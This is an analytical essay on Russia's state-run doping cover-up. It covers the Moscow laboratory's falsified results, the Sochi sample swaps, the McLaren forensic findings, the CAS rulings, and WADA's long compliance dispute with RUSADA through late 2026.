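From late 2011 to August 2015, the WADA-accredited Moscow laboratory detected drugs in hundreds of samples from Russian athletes and reported the samples as clean. In May 2016 WADA appointed Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor and CAS arbitrator, to investigate. Fifty-seven days later, McLaren (2016) concluded in *The Independent Person Report* that Russia's sports ministry had directed the cover-up with help from the FSB, the state security service. In December, *The Independent Person 2nd Report* (McLaren, 2016) added evidence on individual athletes and many more forensic results.

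Doping was common in Russian sport before this scheme began. Coaches supplied steroids, and corrupt testers warned athletes about tests or let somebody else provide the urine. But coaches made mistakes, and WADA kept improving its methods. Russia did badly at the 2010 Winter Olympics in Vancouver and was due to host the next Winter Games in Sochi. The ministry took control of the doping and relied on the laboratory to hide any that the other methods failed to conceal.

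### Positives that disappeared

The laboratory screened A samples as usual. When a screen pointed to a banned drug, the analysts stopped work and sent the sample number, the date and the athlete's sex and sport to a contact working for the ministry. The contact asked RUSADA, which held the doping control forms, to identify the athlete. Yuri Nagornykh, the deputy sports minister, then consulted coaches and officials about the athlete and issued one of two orders. "Quarantine" meant the laboratory finished the analysis under the normal rules. "Save" meant it did no further analysis, entered a negative result in ADAMS and changed its own database, the Laboratory Information Management System (LIMS), to match.

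An exchange from October 2013 shows how routine this was. The laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, forwarded a list of suspicious results from recent competitions and training camps. The same day, he received orders to save 11 athletes, including four cyclists with EPO in their urine and three handball players with growth hormone in their blood. He was told to quarantine four others, including competitors from France, Croatia and Azerbaijan.

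The number on the bottle is supposed to hide the athlete's identity, but RUSADA could match every number to a name. The confirmation analysis and the B bottle gave no protection either, because the laboratory stopped work before reaching them. An auditor who compared ADAMS, WADA's database, with LIMS, the laboratory's own records system, would have found no discrepancy.

McLaren recovered emails and spreadsheets from Rodchenkov's hard drives and compared them with ADAMS. The totals grew between the two reports.

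| | July 2016 | December 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive screens identified | 643 | more than 1,000 |
| Orders from the ministry | 577 | more than 800 |
| Positive screens entered as negative in ADAMS | 312 | more than 500 |

McLaren counted more than 1,231 hidden samples, including results that the laboratory never entered in ADAMS. The 577 orders in the first report concerned 29 Olympic sports as well as Paralympic and non-Olympic ones. Athletics (139) and weightlifting (117) made up 44% of the orders.

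Some of these screens would not have become violations. The amount of the drug might have been below a threshold, the athlete might have had a medical exemption, or the drug might have been banned only in competition. But McLaren thought the vast majority would have been positive tests.

The ministry mostly hid the positive tests of medal winners and promising athletes. According to McLaren, it let the positives of 88% of the foreign athletes be reported. This selective protection made the scheme more damaging than no testing would have been, because in the doping game the probability of detection fell to almost zero for a protected Russian, while a foreign rival tested in Russia still faced the ordinary risk.

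### The problem of the B bottle

The laboratory had no control over samples athletes gave abroad, so before major events it tested Russian athletes to see whether the drugs would leave their bodies in time. Rodchenkov also developed a mixture of steroids that he expected to be detectable for no more than three to five days. With a five-day window, six random tests a year have an 8% chance of catching a single dose, compared with 15% for the ten-day window in the earlier example.

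No Russian tested positive at the London Olympics in 2012. But some athletes were still taking older steroids from their coaches, and when the IOC later retested samples from 25 of the Russians, eight were positive. Most of the positive samples contained turinabol. Rodchenkov had helped discover how to detect its long-lasting traces and published the method in 2012, while running the cover-up.

Samples stored in Moscow were a more urgent danger. On 27 September 2012 WADA told the Moscow laboratory to send 67 of them, collected from 56 athletes before the London Games, to the laboratory in Lausanne. Rodchenkov knew that ten of the athletes had dirty samples. He refilled the A bottles of eight with their own stored clean urine. He had none for the other two, so he diluted one sample and replaced the other with urine that contained less of the drug. Nobody in Moscow could yet open a B bottle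 without destroying the cap, so the eight athletes had clean A bottles and dirty B bottles.

This was enough as long as nobody opened a B bottle after a negative A result, which laboratories do not normally do. The ministry did not want to depend on that at Sochi. The FSB had been working on the bottles since 2011 and first managed to open and reclose one in February 2013. The laboratory then tried the swaps at the student games in Kazan that July. A ministry spreadsheet from the event lists 32 athletes with positive screens, 17 Russians and 15 foreigners. The ministry saved all the Russians, eight of whom won medals, and quarantined all the foreigners. After the athletics World Championships in Moscow in August, Rodchenkov swapped the samples of four or five Russians before the laboratory shipped them to Lausanne.

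### The swaps at Sochi

Foreign scientists worked in the laboratory at the 2014 Winter Olympics, so Rodchenkov could not simply falsify results there. The bottles had to contain clean urine before analysis began. The table is based on McLaren's reconstruction, which relies heavily on Rodchenkov's testimony.

| Step | Safeguard it defeated |
|---|---|
| Before the Games, selected athletes supplied clean urine, which the FSB stored next to the laboratory | DNA comparison, because the replacement urine was the athlete's own |
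| After a test, the athlete photographed the form and sent the picture to an official | The anonymous sample number |
| At night, a laboratory employee passed the bottles through a hole in the wall to a room outside the secure area | The chain of custody and the presence of foreign staff |
| An FSB officer took the B bottles away and brought them back open | The tamper-evident seal and the B bottle as a separate check |
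| Rodchenkov's team put in the clean urine and added salt or water until its density matched the figure on the form | The tester's measurement of density |
| The day staff analysed the replacement urine normally | The accuracy of the laboratory's methods |

The FSB officer had a pass as an employee of a maintenance contractor. Rodchenkov said the FSB also watched a WADA observer so that it could warn the people swapping samples if the observer came to the laboratory at night.

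A list drawn up for the Games named 37 protected athletes. Officials added others at short notice, including members of the women's ice hockey team, and Rodchenkov worried that he had no clean urine for them. No Russian tested positive at the Games.

The swaps continued in Moscow afterwards, at about five to 20 samples a month. They had become harder because, from January 2014, WADA required laboratories to enter a steroid profile for every sample in ADAMS, so the replacement urine had to resemble the athlete's earlier samples. The laboratory therefore built a catalogue of clean urine and sometimes mixed urine from two people. In other cases it invented the profile or left it blank, as it did for eight weightlifters whose values Christiane Ayotte, the head of the Montreal laboratory, judged to be clear positives.

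### Warnings and witnesses

WADA had reasons to suspect the Moscow laboratory well before Sochi. The discus thrower Darya Pishchalnikova was one of the two athletes for whom Rodchenkov had no clean urine in 2012, and the Lausanne laboratory found a steroid in her sample. On 23 December 2012 she wrote to WADA that somebody had swapped the A samples in the batch, and asked it to test all the B bottles. She had a motive to blame others because she had just tested positive, but WADA could have checked her claim by opening bottles already in Switzerland. It did not, and her federation banned her for ten years.

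In March 2013 the Lausanne laboratory destroyed all 67 samples, although WADA had asked it to keep them. It blamed an administrative misunderstanding. An independent commission later rejected this explanation but could not establish what had happened. In July 2013 a British newspaper reported allegations of cover-ups at the Moscow laboratory, which was due to run the testing at the Sochi Olympics seven months later.

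Vitaly Stepanov, a former RUSADA employee, first approached WADA in 2010. He and his wife, the runner Yuliya Stepanova, eventually took their evidence to the German broadcaster ARD, which showed its documentary on Russian athletics in early December 2014. On 9 December WADA ordered the Moscow laboratory to keep its samples and planned an unannounced visit, but the inspectors needed visas, and the ministry learned of the visit from their applications.

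Rodchenkov listed 37 dirty samples in storage. The FSB came to open bottles on 12 December, and the laboratory refilled as many as it could. It also destroyed at least 1,417 older samples, which the rules allowed it to discard after 90 days. When the inspectors arrived on 17 December, they found about 3,000 samples in a laboratory that could hold 8,000 to 10,000.

WADA also set up an independent commission under Richard Pound, its founding president, with McLaren as one of the three members. In November 2015 the commission reported that coaches had doped athletes, testers had taken bribes and samples had been destroyed. In January 2016 it reported that athletes had paid to have their cases delayed or suppressed, and that officials of the international athletics federation were involved. Its mandate covered only athletics, and it thought the laboratory's staff were at the centre of the cover-up.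 WADA suspended the laboratory the day after the first report and withdrew its accreditation in April 2016.

The ministry's role became clear only when Rodchenkov spoke. In May 2016 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast Stepanov's account, based on recorded conversations with Rodchenkov. Four days later *The New York Times* published Rodchenkov's description of the swaps at Sochi.

Rodchenkov is a flawed witness because he had run the laboratory, developed the steroid mixture, destroyed evidence and signed on as an FSB agent. McLaren thought the risk of deportation from the United States gave Rodchenkov a reason to tell the truth, but it could equally have given him a reason to tell a valuable story, true or not. His account is credible because other people could check much of it against sample bottles and documents.

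### What the bottles showed

McLaren's forensic expert first opened and reclosed unused bottles, leaving marks inside the caps that were visible only under a microscope. The expert then looked for similar marks on the Russian bottles and found them on every B bottle examined from the Sochi Olympics, though the second report gives the number of these bottles as 44 in one chapter and 96 in another.

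Such a result would mean little if ordinary handling left the same marks. The best evidence that it does not comes from the samples WADA took from Moscow. Investigators located 26 of the 37 on Rodchenkov's list, and he told them that one of the 26 had never been opened. The expert, who did not know which one, found marks on the other 25 and none on that one. A random guess would have had a 1 in 26 chance of picking the unopened bottle. This is good evidence, though a larger set of unopened bottles from other countries would have made a stronger comparison.

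Marks on a cap suggest that somebody opened the bottle, but they do not identify the person or prove that the contents changed. McLaren's team could not find Rodchenkov's fingerprints or DNA on the Sochi bottles.

A kidney specialist reviewed the salt levels in the protected athletes' Sochi samples and concluded that six were too high for a healthy person's urine and two were too low. This fits Rodchenkov's account that his team added salt or water. Normal salt levels in the remaining samples are only weak evidence against his account, because clean urine of roughly the right density needed little adjustment.

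DNA could show whether the urine came from somebody else. Samples from two women on the ice hockey team contained male DNA. Both players were among the late additions for whom Rodchenkov had doubted there was clean urine. For athletes on the original list, the DNA matched, but it would have matched whether the sample was honest or had been swapped for their own clean urine.

The samples from December 2014 were more revealing because the laboratory had been in a hurry. At least eight contained DNA that did not match the athlete or another sample under the same name. One male skater had given three samples at Sochi with matching DNA, but the urine in his bottle from October 2014 came from another person.

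These tests found no drugs because the swaps had removed the dirty urine. Investigators could therefore show that someone had tampered with a sample, but usually not which substance the athlete had taken.

### Russia's reply

After the first report, the Russian government suspended and later dismissed Nagornykh and two other officials. Vitaly Mutko, who had been sports minister throughout, became deputy prime minister. Rodchenkov said Mutko had known of the scheme, and McLaren found an email attributing to Mutko the decision to save a foreign footballer playing in Russia. McLaren could not say whether anyone at the highest level of the state or the FSB had approved what the FSB's officers did.

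The Investigative Committee of the Russian Federation, the country's main federal investigating authority, rejected the entire account of Sochi. By January 2018, according to its *Investigators get more evidence disclaiming Rodchenkov’s allegations of swapping urine samples*, its officers had interviewed more than 700 athletes, coaches, medical staff and officials, and none had reported doping or the steroid mixture. Employees of the Sochi laboratory swore that nobody had swapped samples. The committee charged Rodchenkov with abuse of power and destroying samples, and complained that foreign authorities and sports bodies had ignored its requests for evidence.

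Its most specific evidence was paperwork for 15 athletes, which showed that their samples had reached the laboratory in the daytime and gone for testing within 30 minutes to two hours. If the records are accurate, nobody could have made the overnight swaps Rodchenkov described before these samples were analysed.

But the records came from the laboratory accused of falsifying its data. According to Rodchenkov, the employee who registered the samples also passed the bottles through the wall. The interviews are weak evidence too, since the witnesses would have had to incriminate themselves or their employers to the state. The committee's statement does not explain the male DNA in the women's samples.

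The Russian Paralympic Committee had a better point in 2016 when it told CAS that McLaren's evidence was one-sided, although McLaren noted that it chose not to cross-examine him. He did not try to interview anyone living in Russia for the first report. He explained that Russian witnesses had been afraid to speak to the earlier commission and that meetings with officials had been little use. He also had less than two months for the first report, and in the second he had to correct the ingredients of the steroid mixture and the time of the FSB's visit in December 2014. These errors do not affect the main findings, but the findings would have been harder to dismiss if McLaren had taken longer and put his evidence to the people he accused.

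### Thirty-nine athletes before CAS

McLaren found that more than 1,000 Russian athletes had been involved in the manipulation or had benefited from it. He sent WADA evidence on 695 of them and 19 foreigners, and thought that 246 might have taken part knowingly. He left it to the sports bodies to decide whether the evidence was enough to convict any of them.

An IOC commission under Denis Oswald took on this task for Sochi. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the IOC found that 43 Russians had broken the doping rules, disqualified them and excluded them from all future Olympics. All but one appealed. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (2018) decided 39 of the cases on 1 February. It cleared 28 athletes and reinstated their results. It confirmed violations by the other 11 but reduced their life bans to exclusion from the Games in PyeongChang, which began the following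 week.

The CAS panels decided only whether the evidence proved a violation by each of the 39 athletes. They had no mandate to decide whether there had been an organised scheme at the Sochi laboratory, so they did not rule that it was an invention. If, hypothetically, investigators knew that 80% of the 39 had cheated but could not tell which ones, they could be certain of a large scheme. Banning everyone would still punish about eight innocent people.

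The swaps also meant that the IOC could not rely on strict liability to convict athletes, because the samples no longer contained a banned substance. The IOC had to prove what each athlete had done, such as using a drug or helping to tamper with a sample.

The cases of the skier Alexander Legkov and the bobsledder Aleksandr Zubkov show how much the outcome depended on the evidence against each athlete. Legkov had won the 50-kilometre race at Sochi. According to FasterSkier's *IOC Posts Decision*, a second laboratory had independently confirmed that somebody had tampered with two of his bottles. The panel still cleared him because it considered the circumstantial evidence too weak without direct evidence against him. Zubkov's violation stood. The Sports Integrity Initiative (2018) attributes the different outcomes to the salt content of their stored urine.

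An official could have opened an athlete's bottle without the athlete's knowledge. But if a sample has a salt level impossible in human urine and the DNA is the athlete's own, somebody must have altered urine that came from the athlete. The obvious source is the clean urine that protected athletes had supplied beforehand. An athlete might still have supplied it believing it was for an ordinary check, but that is less plausible if the athlete also sent an official a photograph of the doping control form.

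The IOC objected that CAS had required more evidence than earlier panels, and regretted that it had not taken the proven manipulation into account in the other 28 cases. WADA (2018) expressed "serious concern" and insisted that all 39 had been part of the doping programme. Both had reason to worry, because a court that demands direct evidence rewards those who destroy it most thoroughly. But a list of the people officials meant to protect does not prove what each of them did, so CAS was right to require more before taking away a medal.

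Sports bodies can punish the organisations behind a scheme without proof against every athlete. The IOC suspended the Russian Olympic Committee in December 2017 but invited selected Russians to compete in PyeongChang. Individual officials could also be hard to punish. Kisliakova and Stewart explain in *What is the disciplinary jurisdiction of a sports federation* that CAS overturned Mutko's permanent ban from attending the Olympics.

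### One principal behind every check

The scheme depended on the Moscow laboratory's skill at finding drugs, because the ministry could hide only the positives that the laboratory found. Even one of WADA's double-blind test samples would probably not have exposed the scheme, because it would not have matched a Russian medal hope and the ministry would have had no reason to have it reported as negative.

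Inspectors could compare the laboratory's results with its database, and the forms with RUSADA's files. The people who kept these apparently separate records all took instructions from the ministry. Although the laboratory was wholly independent on paper, witnesses told McLaren that employees who refused to cooperate would have lost their jobs.

Suppose a laboratory, a national agency and a ministry each have a 10% chance of being corrupt. If they are independent, the chance that all three are corrupt is one in 1,000. If the ministry controls the other two, the chance is one in ten. WADA could miss this difference if it inspected each body separately.

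WADA came close to breaking this chain of command in 2011, when Rodchenkov was absent because of illness and under criminal investigation in Russia. WADA told the ministry that it would appoint a foreign director if he was unlikely to return. According to McLaren, the ministry knew that a foreigner would make the manipulation much harder, and Mutko reinstated Rodchenkov.

The decisive evidence came from places the ministry did not control. A London laboratory analysed Sochi samples stored in a freezer in Lausanne, and Rodchenkov had taken his files to the United States. McLaren also asked for the Moscow laboratory's server data and for more than 300 samples still stored there. He did not receive the samples because Russian investigators had sealed the storage area, and the server data was unavailable.

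## How WADA judges a national agency, and the fight over the Moscow data

WADA made access to the Moscow laboratory's server data a condition of RUSADA's return to good standing. It finally copied the data in January 2019 and concluded that somebody had altered it. The case became the hardest test of a power WADA had gained in April 2018, which let it seek penalties under fixed rules against a national agency and, through it, a country.

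### What WADA could not do before 2018

WADA's board declared RUSADA non-compliant on 18 November 2015, nine days after the independent commission's first report. RUSADA had to stop testing. UKAD, the British agency, took over planning and conducting tests in Russia the following month, according to RUSADA's own history.

No rule set the penalties for a country's non-compliance, so WADA could not impose a fine, move a championship or keep a team out of the Olympics. Sports bodies made those decisions separately and reached different results. In 2016 the athletics federation and the International Paralympic Committee excluded Russian teams, and CAS upheld both decisions. The IOC let each federation decide which Russians could compete in Rio. A Russian athlete's chances of competing therefore depended on the sport, although the ministry had protected athletes in many sports.

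WADA's board had also decided for itself whether RUSADA had broken the rules. Under the compliance standard that took effect in April 2018, WADA has to prove a disputed allegation to CAS. WADA revised the standard in 2021 and 2024, and another version applies from 1 January 2027.

### Questionnaires and audits

Under the 2027 version of WADA's *International Standard for Code Compliance by Signatories* (2025), WADA begins monitoring by sending each Signatory a questionnaire, at most once every three years, and comparing the answers with ADAMS and other sources. If it suspects a serious failing, it can demand specific information at any time, usually with a 21-day deadline. Failing to answer is itself a breach.

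WADA also audits some agencies. It chooses them by risk, which can mean a history of doping, outstanding results by the country's athletes, credible intelligence or a laboratory in the country. Auditors usually spend two or three days at the agency's offices and look for evidence that its work matches its reports. They can also audit an agency by video or in writing.

An agency gets at least a month's notice of a visit and can propose other dates, while an athlete in the registered testing pool gets no notice. The difference is partly justified, because auditors need to meet the right staff and an agency would struggle to invent years of testing records in a month. But announced audits work well for finding incompetent agencies and poorly for finding dishonest ones, because a month is plenty of time for a ministry to brief employees and remove awkward files. In December 2014 the Moscow laboratory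 needed only about a week to destroy more than 1,400 samples.

### Three grades of failure

WADA grades each requirement by its importance to clean sport. The table gives examples for a national agency, with the usual deadlines and some of the consequences.

| Grade | Examples | Time to correct | First consequences | If the failure continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Keeping education records | 9 months | Outside monitoring at the agency's expense | Supervision of all its work after two years |
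| High Priority | Chain of custody, the agency's independence | 6 months | Fine, outside supervision or takeover, no new championships for the country | Officials barred from major events after one year, athletes after two |
| Critical | Surprise testing, paying laboratories on time, answering WADA's questions | 3 months | Fine, outside supervision or takeover, officials barred from major events, limits on hosting championships | Athletes, flag and anthem barred from major events after one year |

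These are starting points, and CAS can depart from them. Even when a country's team is excluded, WADA has to consider whether athletes could compete as neutrals if they can show that the failure did not affect them.

WADA treats a national agency's independence as only a High Priority requirement, while paying a laboratory on time is Critical, which is odd after the Russian scandal. The grade matters because WADA can seek heavier penalties for bad faith or a cover-up only if the agency has also broken a Critical requirement. A ministry that interferes with testing will often cause such a breach, for example by stopping the agency from pursuing positive results, but WADA would then have to prove both the interference and its effect.

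WADA sets generous deadlines. An agency with a Critical failing has three months to correct it and can get up to three more. If it then presents a convincing plan, WADA can put it on a "watchlist" for another four months. The failing can therefore last ten months, plus the time WADA's committees need, before WADA formally alleges non-compliance. WADA can shorten this procedure in urgent cases.

An agency that corrects a failing before any penalty takes effect normally avoids the penalty. If the case has already reached the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), the agency may still have to pay costs and accept measures that make up for the harm. An athlete who stops doping after a positive test gets no such leniency. WADA's priority is a working agency in every country, so its patience is reasonable when an agency lacks money or staff, but an agency acting in bad faith can use that patience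 to delay.

### From the review committee to CAS

WADA's staff refer unresolved cases to the Compliance Review Committee, a panel of specialists who must declare conflicts of interest. The committee recommends whether to bring a case and what penalty to seek. WADA's Executive Committee, where governments and the Olympic Movement share the seats, makes the decision. If it disagrees with a recommendation, it must first send the matter back to the specialists, but it can still overrule a revised recommendation.

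Kenya's case shows how the procedure works when an agency cooperates. An audit in May 2024 found several Critical failings, and on 11 September 2025 the Executive Committee alleged non-compliance. According to Athletics Africa's *WADA adds NADO Kenya to compliance ‘watchlist’*, the agency then made enough progress within its 21-day deadline for WADA to move it to the watchlist on 30 October. It had until 2 March 2026 to finish its corrections, or WADA would send a new formal notice without another vote. Nearly two years could pass between the audit and a penalty, even in a case WADA considered serious.

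If a Signatory does not dispute the allegation within 21 days, the allegation and the proposed penalties become final. If it does, WADA must prove to three CAS arbitrators that non-compliance is more likely than not, a standard known as the balance of probabilities. Penalties normally take effect only after the ruling, although CAS can order urgent measures earlier.

If WADA's case succeeds, sports bodies can exclude a country's president, ministers, judges, senior officers and members of its security services from the Olympics, even though WADA is a private foundation with no legal authority over these officials. This gives a government a reason to care about its agency's compliance. However, the rules exempt guests of the host country's head of state or prime minister. Vladimir Putin attended the opening of the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing as a guest of China's president while penalties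 against Russia were in force.

### The bargain of September 2018

In October 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA an extract from the Moscow laboratory's database, LIMS, covering samples from January 2012 to August 2015. The extract contained suspicious screening results that the laboratory had neither confirmed nor reported in ADAMS. The staff had evidently not cleaned up the database completely when they falsified results.

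A suspicious screen can have an innocent explanation, so WADA needed the data from the instruments and, where possible, the urine. As an added condition for reinstating RUSADA, it required Russia to give access to the stored samples and to the electronic data for every analysis from 2011 to 2015. The Russian sports minister and the head of the Russian Olympic Committee replied in November 2017 that the samples were evidence in a criminal investigation and could not leave the country's control. According to CAS, they did not address the electronic data in their letters. By May 2018 the review committee had seen no progress.

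On 20 September 2018, instead of continuing to wait for the data, WADA's Executive Committee reinstated RUSADA on condition that it deliver the data by 31 December and the samples in 2019. WADA also softened its demand that Russia publicly accept McLaren's findings. It let Russia accept a report by an IOC commission instead, which had found no documented proof that the highest state authorities were involved.

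Critics called this a surrender, arguing that WADA was giving up its main source of pressure before it had received anything in return. Beckie Scott, a former Olympic skiing champion who chaired WADA's athlete committee, resigned from the review committee over its support for reinstatement. Linda Helleland, a Norwegian politician and WADA's vice-president, voted against reinstatement.

WADA's stronger argument was that this pressure had not worked. RUSADA had been non-compliant for almost three years, and the data was still in Moscow. The old declaration of non-compliance predated the 2018 standard and carried no fixed penalties. By reinstating RUSADA, WADA gave up a weak penalty but gained a promise it could enforce, because under the new rules failure to deliver the data would be a fresh Critical breach.

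### Copying and comparing the data

A WADA team audited RUSADA's offices and procedures over two days in December 2018, while the Moscow laboratory remained closed to inspectors. SBS's *WADA completes RUSADA audit but still no access to lab* quoted WADA's director general, Olivier Niggli, calling the audit an important step towards RUSADA becoming a trusted partner again. The inspectors could check how RUSADA worked in 2018, but the evidence about 2011 to 2015 was in the laboratory, which RUSADA did not control.

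Russian officials then turned away the team that came for the data, saying that Russian law did not allow its equipment. WADA copied the data in January 2019, after the deadline had passed, and did not penalise the delay. If people were still altering the system, as WADA later alleged, the delay gave them more time to do it.

The copy now had to agree with the whistleblower's. Suppose the older copy contained a suspicious screen for a steroid in 2013 and the new one did not. Somebody must have removed the entry from one database or planted it in the other. The mismatch alone could not reveal which, so WADA's investigators looked for traces of tampering in the newer material. Doping.nl's *CAS 2020/O/6689 World Anti-Doping Agency v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency* lists the changes WADA alleged. They included:

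- back-dating, in which somebody sets a computer's clock to an earlier date so that new changes look old
- formatting disks and securely erasing files, which makes deleted data hard to recover
- deleting backups and replacing whole databases
- removing selected commands from the logs that record what users did

Deleting a record hides evidence of a drug, deleting the backup removes the copy that the record could be compared with, and editing the log hides the deletion. An accidental disk failure would not selectively remove commands from a log. WADA also alleged that somebody had planted messages in the database to make it look as though Rodchenkov, the laboratory's former director, had extorted money from athletes.

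An independent copy is a powerful check even if it is incomplete. If a verifier holds copies of 10% of a laboratory's records, and somebody deletes 20 records without knowing which ones were copied, the chance that at least one deletion shows up is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. WADA's copy was far more complete than this for 2012 to mid-2015, but it did not cover 2011, so for that year investigators had to rely on traces in the system itself.

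The tampering partly succeeded even though it was discovered. The whistleblower's extract could show that a suspicious result had existed, but prosecutors also needed the underlying measurements to convict an athlete, and some of those were gone.

### What CAS decided

On 9 December 2019 WADA's Executive Committee endorsed four years of penalties. RUSADA's supervisory board opposed the decision in a statement published by the Russian Olympic Committee, *RUSADA's Supervisory Board is against the decision endorsed by WADA's Executive Committee*. RUSADA's director, Yury Ganus, disagreed with the board and openly accused the authorities of manipulating the data. RUSADA's founders dismissed him in August 2020 after alleging financial irregularities, which he denied.

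CAS heard the case (CAS 2020/O/6689) from 2 to 5 November 2020. The IOC, several other sports bodies and two groups of Russian athletes (44 people in all) also took part, because the penalties would affect them. The parties filed more than 48,000 pages. Sports Integrity Initiative (2021) noted that the 186-page award reached the merits only on page 112, and said it showed how the Russian state had orchestrated RUSADA's defence.

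The panel ruled for WADA on the main question, finding that RUSADA had failed to deliver authentic data. It rejected RUSADA's claim that nobody had changed or deleted any results. It blamed the Russian authorities for extensive manipulation and wrote that the steps taken to deceive WADA "could hardly be more serious". Cyclingnews' *CAS slams Russia doping scheme as 'cover up of cover-up'* quotes the panel's finding that the deletions were intentional and served to hide the laboratory's misconduct.

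RUSADA reasonably objected that the state's investigators held the laboratory's computers. In CAS (2020), the panel held that this did not matter, because Signatories are strictly liable for meeting the rules' requirements, just as athletes are strictly liable for what is in their urine. RUSADA had accepted a duty to produce a result, even though it needed other people's help to do so.

Strict liability is hard on the agency's staff but difficult to avoid. WADA has no contract with the Russian state and cannot take it to CAS. If RUSADA could escape liability by blaming the investigators, any government could protect itself by moving the evidence to a department that had never signed the Code. Strict liability does not make an agency independent, however. The panel ordered RUSADA to look for the authentic data and investigate the cases affected by the deletions. RUSADA replied that it had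 no jurisdiction over the data, Athletics Illustrated reported.

### Why four years became two

The standard requires penalties to be strong enough to deter and to maintain public confidence, but no stronger than necessary. The panel therefore applied a proportionality test, asking whether each measure could achieve its aim, whether a milder one would do, and whether the aim justified the burden on those affected. It also wanted to encourage a new generation of Russian athletes to take part in clean sport. A Russian who was 18 at the time of the award was about eight to 13 during the period the manipulated data covered.

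The panel set the penalties at two years from 17 December 2020. They covered the Olympics in Tokyo and Beijing but ended before Paris in 2024, which the four years WADA proposed would have included. RUSADA also had to pay a fine of 10% of its 2019 income or $100,000, whichever was lower, plus 400,000 Swiss francs towards WADA's costs. Even the maximum fine was under 2% of the €7.2 million budget RUSADA reported for 2024.

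Russian athletes who were not serving a ban could compete as neutrals. According to Sports Integrity Initiative (2020), their uniforms had to carry the words "neutral athlete" and no Russian flag, and the anthem could not be played at official venues. The panel allowed national colours and limited use of the name Russia. At both Games the Russians competed in red, white and blue as "ROC", for Russian Olympic Committee, and their champions heard Tchaikovsky instead of the anthem.

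WADA had proposed a stricter rule that would have required athletes to show that the scheme and the altered data did not implicate them. The panel dropped this requirement, which spared honest athletes from having to prove their innocence with records that somebody else had destroyed. The decision also let athletes benefit from the destruction of their records.

WADA was disappointed with the shorter period, but in a statement republished by the Russian Paralympic Committee it called the penalties the strongest any country had received for doping offences. iNADO (2020), the association of national agencies, argued that the panel had weakened the sanctions and sent a "confusing message". RUSADA (2021) called the assessment of the evidence one-sided but chose not to appeal.

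The two-year limit is easier to defend as fairness to athletes than as a deterrent to governments. If officials expect the true records to lead to hundreds of bans and lost medals, they may think it worthwhile to destroy them and accept two years without a flag. The incentive to hide evidence grows as the penalty for hiding it becomes milder relative to the penalty for what it would prove.

### Did the bargain pay off?

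WADA defends the 2018 bargain mainly by pointing to what its investigators did with the data afterwards. By April 2026 the investigation, which WADA calls Operation LIMS, had contributed to 302 sanctions against 291 athletes. Federations and the ITA brought the cases, using the Moscow data and McLaren's evidence.

In one case, the Russian athlete Elizaveta Dolzhikova gave a sample in November 2014 that contained the stimulant tuaminoheptane, and the Moscow laboratory covered up the result (ITA, 2025). The ITA announced the violation in March 2025. On 27 November 2026 the ITA reported that CAS's anti-doping division had sanctioned four Russian rowers, again with the help of LIMS data.

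These results go well beyond what critics expected in 2018. WADA gained the kind of evidence against individuals that most of the Sochi cases had lacked. But even if all 291 sanctioned athletes were among the more than 1,000 whom McLaren linked to the scheme, they would make up fewer than three in ten of that group.

The sanctions were partly due to the whistleblower, whose extract reached WADA eleven months before the bargain, so they do not prove that the bargain was wise in every detail. Without the extract, investigators would have had much more trouble recognising the altered records, and Russia might have received credit for handing over a carefully cleaned database. The risk was acceptable because WADA could compare the delivery with the extract. WADA could have reduced the risk further by refusing to reinstate RUSADA until it had copied and checked the data, though Russia might then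 have delivered nothing.

It is now largely too late to bring new cases from the laboratory's records, because the Code gives agencies ten years from a violation to start proceedings and the scheme ended in August 2015. The total can still rise as tribunals finish older cases.

### Why RUSADA is still non-compliant

The CAS penalties expired in December 2022, but to become compliant RUSADA still has to satisfy WADA's staff, then the review committee and finally the Executive Committee. In 2022 WADA's president, Witold Bańka, promised not to take Russian documents at face value and mentioned interviews and visits as possible checks, according to Flashscore.

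An audit in September 2022 found that Russian sports law did not match the Code, which was a new problem. RUSADA disputed the resulting allegation in October 2023, and in November WADA announced that it had taken the case to CAS. eNCA's *WADA sends Russian anti-doping agency case to arbitration* reported that two unfinished inquiries were also preventing reinstatement.

Russia changed its anti-doping law in June 2026. Balakirev, in *Антидопинговое законодательство в РФ приведено в соответствие с кодексом WADA*, reports that the amendments, which Putin signed, recognise RUSADA's place in Russian sport and require it to be a Signatory. Anti-doping work in Russia must now follow the Code and the rules of international anti-doping bodies. The amendments remove a legal conflict, but they cannot show whether officials will interfere with RUSADA.

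The change made a settlement at CAS possible. In August the sports minister, Mikhail Degtyarev, announced that Russia was leaving the arbitration on agreed terms. According to *Дегтярев заявил, что ожидает восстановления РУСАДА в правах осенью* (Balakirev, 2026), he expected auditors to visit and hoped for reinstatement in the autumn. He also offered to pay Russia's overdue contributions to WADA.

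The visit has stalled. Lenta.ru's *Глава WADA оценил уровень доверия к российской антидопинговой системе* (2026) reports that RUSADA's director general, Veronika Loginova, said in September that WADA's experts were unwilling to travel to Russia because they feared for their safety. This is RUSADA's account of WADA's reasons. WADA's rules would allow a remote audit, but auditors working by video see mainly what the agency chooses to show them, which is a serious weakness in a country where officials falsified a laboratory's database. But if auditors cannot travel and WADA will not accept a remote audit, RUSADA could meet every requirement and have no way to prove it.

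According to Teige's *Who Checks Russia's Skiers?* (2026), WADA confirmed on 6 November 2026 that RUSADA remained non-compliant. Russian skiers were returning to international competition at the time, which was possible because non-compliance no longer carries a doping-related ban on the country's athletes.

### Doping sanctions and the war in Ukraine

Most of the restrictions on Russian athletes since 2022 have been a response to the full-scale invasion of Ukraine rather than to doping. After the invasion, many federations excluded Russian athletes or admitted them only as neutrals. Russians competed as neutrals at the Paris Olympics for the same reason, and had to meet conditions about their support for the war and their links to the military.

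| Measure | Reason | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral status under the CAS award, from December 2020 | Manipulated laboratory data | Expired in December 2022 |
| RUSADA's non-compliance | Doping controls | Still in force |
| IOC suspension of the Russian Olympic Committee, from October 2023 | Its absorption of sports bodies in occupied Ukrainian regions | Provisionally lifted in July 2026 |
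| Exclusion of Russians from international athletics, from March 2022 | Invasion of Ukraine | Still in force |

World Athletics ended its seven-year doping suspension of the Russian federation in March 2023 but kept Russian athletes out because of the war in Ukraine. Its president, Sebastian Coe, still opposed their participation in September 2026, according to Euronews' *Seb Coe* (2026). The IOC's decision in July does not certify that Russian testing works, and RUSADA's reinstatement would not oblige a federation to admit Russians whom it excludes over the war.

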